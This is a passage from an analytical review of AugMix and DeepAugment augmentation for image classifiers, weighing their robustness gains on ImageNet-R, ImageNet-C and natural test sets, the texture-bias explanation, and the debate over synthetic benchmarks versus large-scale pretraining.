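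A comparison of publicly released ResNet-50 models by Erichson and colleagues supports the lower end of that range. Networks trained with Mixup, AutoAugment and AugMix all had about 77.5% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet, and their errors on ImageNet-R were 60.4%, 61.0% and 59.0% respectively. CutMix had higher ordinary accuracy, 78.6%, but its ImageNet-R error of 65.2% was worse than the 63.8% of standard training. The AugMix model is probably the one Hendrycks and colleagues released, so the matching score confirms their measurement but doesn't show that a new training run would give the same result. The model's longer training may also account for some of its gain.

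On ImageNet-R, a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix is about as accurate as a ResNet-152 trained without it. The ResNet-152 has more than twice as many parameters and needs more compute every time it runs, whereas AugMix adds compute only during training.

### Adding DeepAugment

The largest gain on a ResNet-50 came from combining AugMix with DeepAugment. To make the DeepAugment images, Hendrycks and colleagues passed the training set through altered versions of two networks, one designed to enlarge images and the other to compress them. The alterations included zeroing or negating some of the networks' weights. They then trained on the two distorted copies of the training set along with the originals.

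The gains from AugMix and DeepAugment are nearly additive on ImageNet-R. AugMix alone lowers the error by 5.0 points, DeepAugment alone by 6.1, and the two together by 10.7. The gains are less additive on ImageNet-C, where AugMix lowers the mCE by 11.4 points, DeepAugment by 16.3, and the combination by 23.1, from 76.7 to 53.6. Combining the methods slightly lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs, and the resulting model still misclassifies more than half of the renditions in ImageNet-R.

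DeepAugment doesn't seem to need trained image networks. Hendrycks and colleagues tried Noise2Net, an untrained network whose random weights change with every batch. It reached 57.6% error on ImageNet-R, about the same as the 57.8% from the two trained networks, and using all three gave 56.0%. Varied distortion seems to be enough, which makes AugMix's reliance on random operations less surprising.

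### Whether the networks rely less on texture

Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the gains on ImageNet-R to reduced reliance on texture. A network trained on photographs may recognise a leopard mainly by its fur, which is missing from a line drawing or an embroidery. AugMix disturbs such surface details by flattening shading, inverting bright areas and smearing fine patterns. If these details are unreliable during training, the network has to rely more on the animal's outline, which a drawing preserves.

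Their evidence for this is indirect. They show that methods that distort texture help with pictures with unfamiliar textures, but they don't measure how much each network relies on texture. ResNet-152 also improved by five points without any new distortion of its training images. They suggest that larger models reduce texture bias too. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives some support for this, having found that designs with higher ImageNet accuracy generally rely less on texture.

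Stylized ImageNet should be a stronger test because it replaces textures outright. It narrowed the gap by 6.4 points, more than AugMix did, which fits the explanation. But the new textures come from paintings, and ImageNet-R contains paintings, so the improvement may simply come from training on similar textures.

A more direct test needs a measure of texture reliance. The usual one, from Geirhos and colleagues' work on Stylized ImageNet, uses pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with a texture of clocks. Shape bias is then

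$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{correct shape answers}}{\text{correct shape answers} + \text{correct texture answers}}$$

People score about 0.96 on shape bias, and most networks score far lower. If the texture explanation is right, AugMix should raise a network's shape bias, and networks with higher shape bias should tend to have lower error on ImageNet-R.

In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) compared shape bias with performance on several test sets, including ImageNet-R, for 48 ResNet-50 models that differed only in their training. They concluded that neither shape bias nor the other differences from human vision they measured could explain generalization as a whole. Adversarially trained networks often followed a different trend from the rest, so a study that includes many of them can find a correlation that doesn't hold for methods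 like AugMix.

Gavrikov and Keuper also found that networks with more shape bias did worse on ordinary ImageNet photographs. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the texture explanation, because AugMix improved results on both photographs and renditions. It also seems to conflict with the 2019 finding that more accurate designs rely less on texture, but that finding came from comparing different architectures. When Gavrikov and Keuper kept the architecture fixed, many of the correlations reported earlier disappeared.

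Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object that the conflict pictures force a choice between two cues. They instead suppressed shape, texture or colour in turn and measured the effect. They found that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, the form of small parts of an object. If so, AugMix may help with drawings for some reason other than texture.

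One could test the texture explanation by removing the texture from ordinary photographs and comparing how much accuracy a standard network and an AugMix network lose. If the explanation is right, the AugMix network should lose less accuracy. It would also help to train one network with only the colour operations and another with only the geometric ones, then score both on ImageNet-R, since geometric operations leave most textures recognisable.

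Burgert and colleagues found that networks for satellite and aerial images rely more on texture, and those for medical images more on colour. A method that weakens these cues could in principle make these networks worse. However, Umakantha and colleagues found that AugMix was among the augmentations that worked well on satellite images when they kept the features of networks trained on ImageNet and retrained only the last layer.

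### Blending or the consistency loss

No published experiment appears to separate the effect of blending from that of the consistency loss on ImageNet-R. Hendrycks and colleagues compared the combinations on CIFAR, and Erichson and colleagues did the same in their ablation of NoisyMix.

Umakantha and colleagues came closest to testing whether the Jensen-Shannon loss contributes to the gain on renditions, by measuring shape bias in networks trained with and without it. The loss tended to raise shape bias in ResNet-50 and raised it a lot in the vision transformer. It also usually helped when they retrained the last layer on pet photographs or satellite images. These results make a contribution plausible, but they didn't test on ImageNet-R, and it is uncertain how shape bias relates to performance there.

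The missing experiment is a single ImageNet run with Google's `--no-jsd` switch, for the same 180 epochs. Without that result, anyone using AugmentAndMix alone shouldn't expect the full five-point gain.

### Blurry photographs, shopfronts, clothes and hard examples

Hendrycks and colleagues tested AugMix on four other natural test sets. The scores in the table are error rates for the first two, mean average precision for clothing, and accuracy for ImageNet-A. Mean average precision is higher when a network ranks the right labels above the wrong ones.

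| Test | Ordinary data | Changed data |
|---|---|---|
| Real Blurry Images, error | 23.9% to 22.5%* | 58.7% to 54.4% |
| Shopfronts in France, error | 27.2% to 26.6% | 56.7% to 55.4% |
| Clothing photographs, precision | 77.6 to 80.4 | 55.1 to 57.3 |
| ImageNet-A, accuracy | 76.1% to 77.5%* | 2.2% to 3.8% |

The asterisks mark scores on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The blurry photographs cover 100 classes and ImageNet-A covers 200, so the columns don't give an exact gap for these two sets.

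**Real Blurry Images** contains 1,000 photographs that the team found by searching Flickr for object names plus the word "blurry". AugMix lowered the error rate on these photographs by 4.3 points. This is about two fifths of its gain on the four synthetic blurs in ImageNet-C, where it cut the plain error rate from 65% to 54%. DeepAugment with AugMix did best on both, with errors of 45% on the synthetic blurs and 51.7% on the real ones. Results on synthetic blur therefore indicate fairly well which methods help with real blur, but they exaggerate how much those methods help.

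Some of the 4.3-point gain reflects better recognition in general. A ResNet-50 with a self-attention module, which helps it relate distant parts of a picture, had almost the same clean error as AugMix and 56.5% error on the blurry photographs. The set has only 1,000 images, so each of these error rates has a margin of about three points either way, and AugMix's two-point lead over that network is weak evidence of a real difference. The set is also too small to rank AugMix against DeepAugment (54.2%) or ResNet-152 (54.3%).

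In **StreetView StoreFronts**, a network sorts shopfronts into 20 types of business, such as bakery or pharmacy. The training images come from the United States, Canada and Mexico in 2019. Changing the year or the camera made little difference to any network, but error roughly doubled on shops in France, where buildings and shop designs differ. AugMix narrowed the gap between French and North American shops by only 0.7 points, from 29.5 to 28.8. Each test has 10,000 images, so a change that small could be due to chance. None of AugMix's nine operations makes a North American pharmacy look like a French one. Still, AugMix was the only augmentation tested that helped at all. DeepAugment raised the error on French shops to 59.1%, and style transfer to 59.3%.

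DeepFashion Remixed tests whether a network can still name the clothes in a photograph when their size, viewpoint or zoom changes, or when something covers more or less of them. AugMix raised the score by 2.8 points on ordinary test images and 2.2 on the changed ones, so the gap grew slightly. The gain on changed images only reflects better performance on ordinary ones. The 2.2 points are an average of uneven gains. The score rose by 6.8 points for clothes that nobody was wearing, which accounts for nearly two fifths of the gain, but it didn't rise at all for clothes that took up little of the picture.

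ImageNet-A consists of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. The standard network therefore has near-zero accuracy, and a network that makes slightly different mistakes can classify a few correctly without being more robust. AugMix reached 3.8% accuracy, but the self-attention network reached 6.9% and pretraining on ImageNet-21K reached 11.4%, with almost the same clean error as AugMix. AugMix gained less on these photographs than its clean accuracy would suggest.

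### The dispute over synthetic tests

These mixed results bear on a disagreement about whether tests like ImageNet-C are useful at all. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. They concluded that robustness to synthetic changes often gives little or no robustness to natural ones.

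Their argument depends on separating robustness from ordinary accuracy. Suppose one model scores 80% on ordinary images and 75% on a changed set, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second is better on the changed set but loses 14 points, while the first loses five. To correct for this, Taori and colleagues fitted a line through the standard models, after rescaling the accuracies, to predict a model's accuracy on changed images from its accuracy on ordinary ones. They call anything above that prediction effective robustness:

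$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{changed}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\big)$$

Here $\beta$ is the prediction from the line. The earlier comparison of AugMix with ResNet-101 roughly made the same correction, using one standard network instead of a line fitted to 78.

AugMix has no effective robustness on ImageNetV2, the newer set of ordinary photographs. It raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on corrupted images from 41.6% to 50.8%, but the model's ImageNetV2 score was still 0.5 points below the prediction, compared with 0.8 points below for the standard ResNet-50.

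Results vary more across their other natural tests. The correlation between effective robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on the natural test was 0.25 for ImageNetV2, 0.06 for ObjectNet (which shows objects in varied scenes) and 0.02 for ImageNet-A, but between 0.50 and 0.65 for four tests made from video frames. They warn against treating these correlations as causal. For example, a network trained on images with altered colour saturation handled that change very well but was no more robust on video.

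Hendrycks and colleagues were replying to an earlier version of the paper by Taori and colleagues. They present their ImageNet-R results as "clear evidence against the hypothesis that robustness interventions cannot help" with natural changes, and they add the blurry photographs as a second case. This is a good answer to a claim that such methods never help. In the published version, Taori and colleagues make the weaker claim that such methods rarely help, which ImageNet-R alone can't refute.

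Taori and colleagues then added ImageNet-R to their tests, and the two groups agree on the numbers. They found effective robustness of 10.2 points for a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix. Across all the models with a robustness method or extra data, robustness to corruptions correlated only weakly with robustness on ImageNet-R (0.35). The correlation was 0.76 within the group that includes augmentation methods and excludes adversarial training. The second figure is more relevant to someone choosing between augmentations, and it suggests that ImageNet-C is a reasonable guide to performance on renditions.

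Scores on synthetic benchmarks are a poor guide to some natural changes. DeepAugment cut the mCE by 16 points but made the network worse on every shopfront test. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore overstate their own evidence when they call their findings "a resounding validation of using synthetic benchmarks".

Mintun and colleagues suggest that robustness to a synthetic change may carry over to a natural change when the two look alike. This could reconcile the two sides, since they tested different natural changes. The results for AugMix fit this explanation fairly well. Its blended images can resemble blur, and it helps with blurry photographs, but nothing it does resembles foreign architecture.

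Mintun and colleagues didn't test the idea on natural images. Their distance measure can't be applied to these directly because it compares images before and after a change, and a photograph of a French bakery has no North American original. Comparing the average features of whole test sets would avoid this problem, but would count a difference in the objects shown as a difference in style. Their suggestion is still a conjecture, though it is the best available explanation.

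### Pretraining on a billion images

The largest improvement on ImageNet-R came from more training data. Using a ResNeXt-101 network with 88 million parameters, Hendrycks and colleagues compared augmentation against pretraining on about a billion Instagram images labelled by hashtag.

| Training of ResNeXt-101 | Photographs | ImageNet-R | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.2% | 57.5% | 66.7 |
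| DeepAugment with AugMix | 6.1% | 47.9% | 44.5 |
| Instagram pretraining | 4.1% | 24.2% | 51.7 |

Pretraining lowered the error on ImageNet-R by 33.3 points, compared with 9.6 for DeepAugment with AugMix. (The paper's text gives the improvement from pretraining as 37.5%, which doesn't match the error rates.) On ImageNet-C, however, augmentation had the lower error by seven points, with about a thousandth of the labelled images.

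The reversal probably occurs because Instagram has many images of drawings, tattoos and toys. ImageNet-R is therefore a change of style for a network trained on ImageNet's photographs, but perhaps not for one trained on Instagram. Hendrycks and colleagues couldn't settle this without examining the pretraining images. Taori and colleagues asked the creators of the Instagram dataset how many renditions it contains, but had not received an answer when they published.

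Results with other large datasets also suggest that a dataset's content matters more than its size. ImageNet-21K has about ten times as many labelled images as the standard training set, yet pretraining on it lowered ResNet-50's ImageNet-R error by only 1.1 points. Taori and colleagues found that several networks trained on 100 million Flickr images, or on the full ImageNet collection, had effective robustness near or below zero on ImageNet-R.

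Someone who needs a classifier for drawings or toys will therefore probably gain more from a model already trained on many such images than from adding AugMix to a network trained on photographs. The 24.2% dates from 2020, so it doesn't show what the best pretrained models can do in 2026. As with ImageNet-C, a good score from a model trained on unfiltered web images is little evidence of how it would perform on a style absent from its training data.
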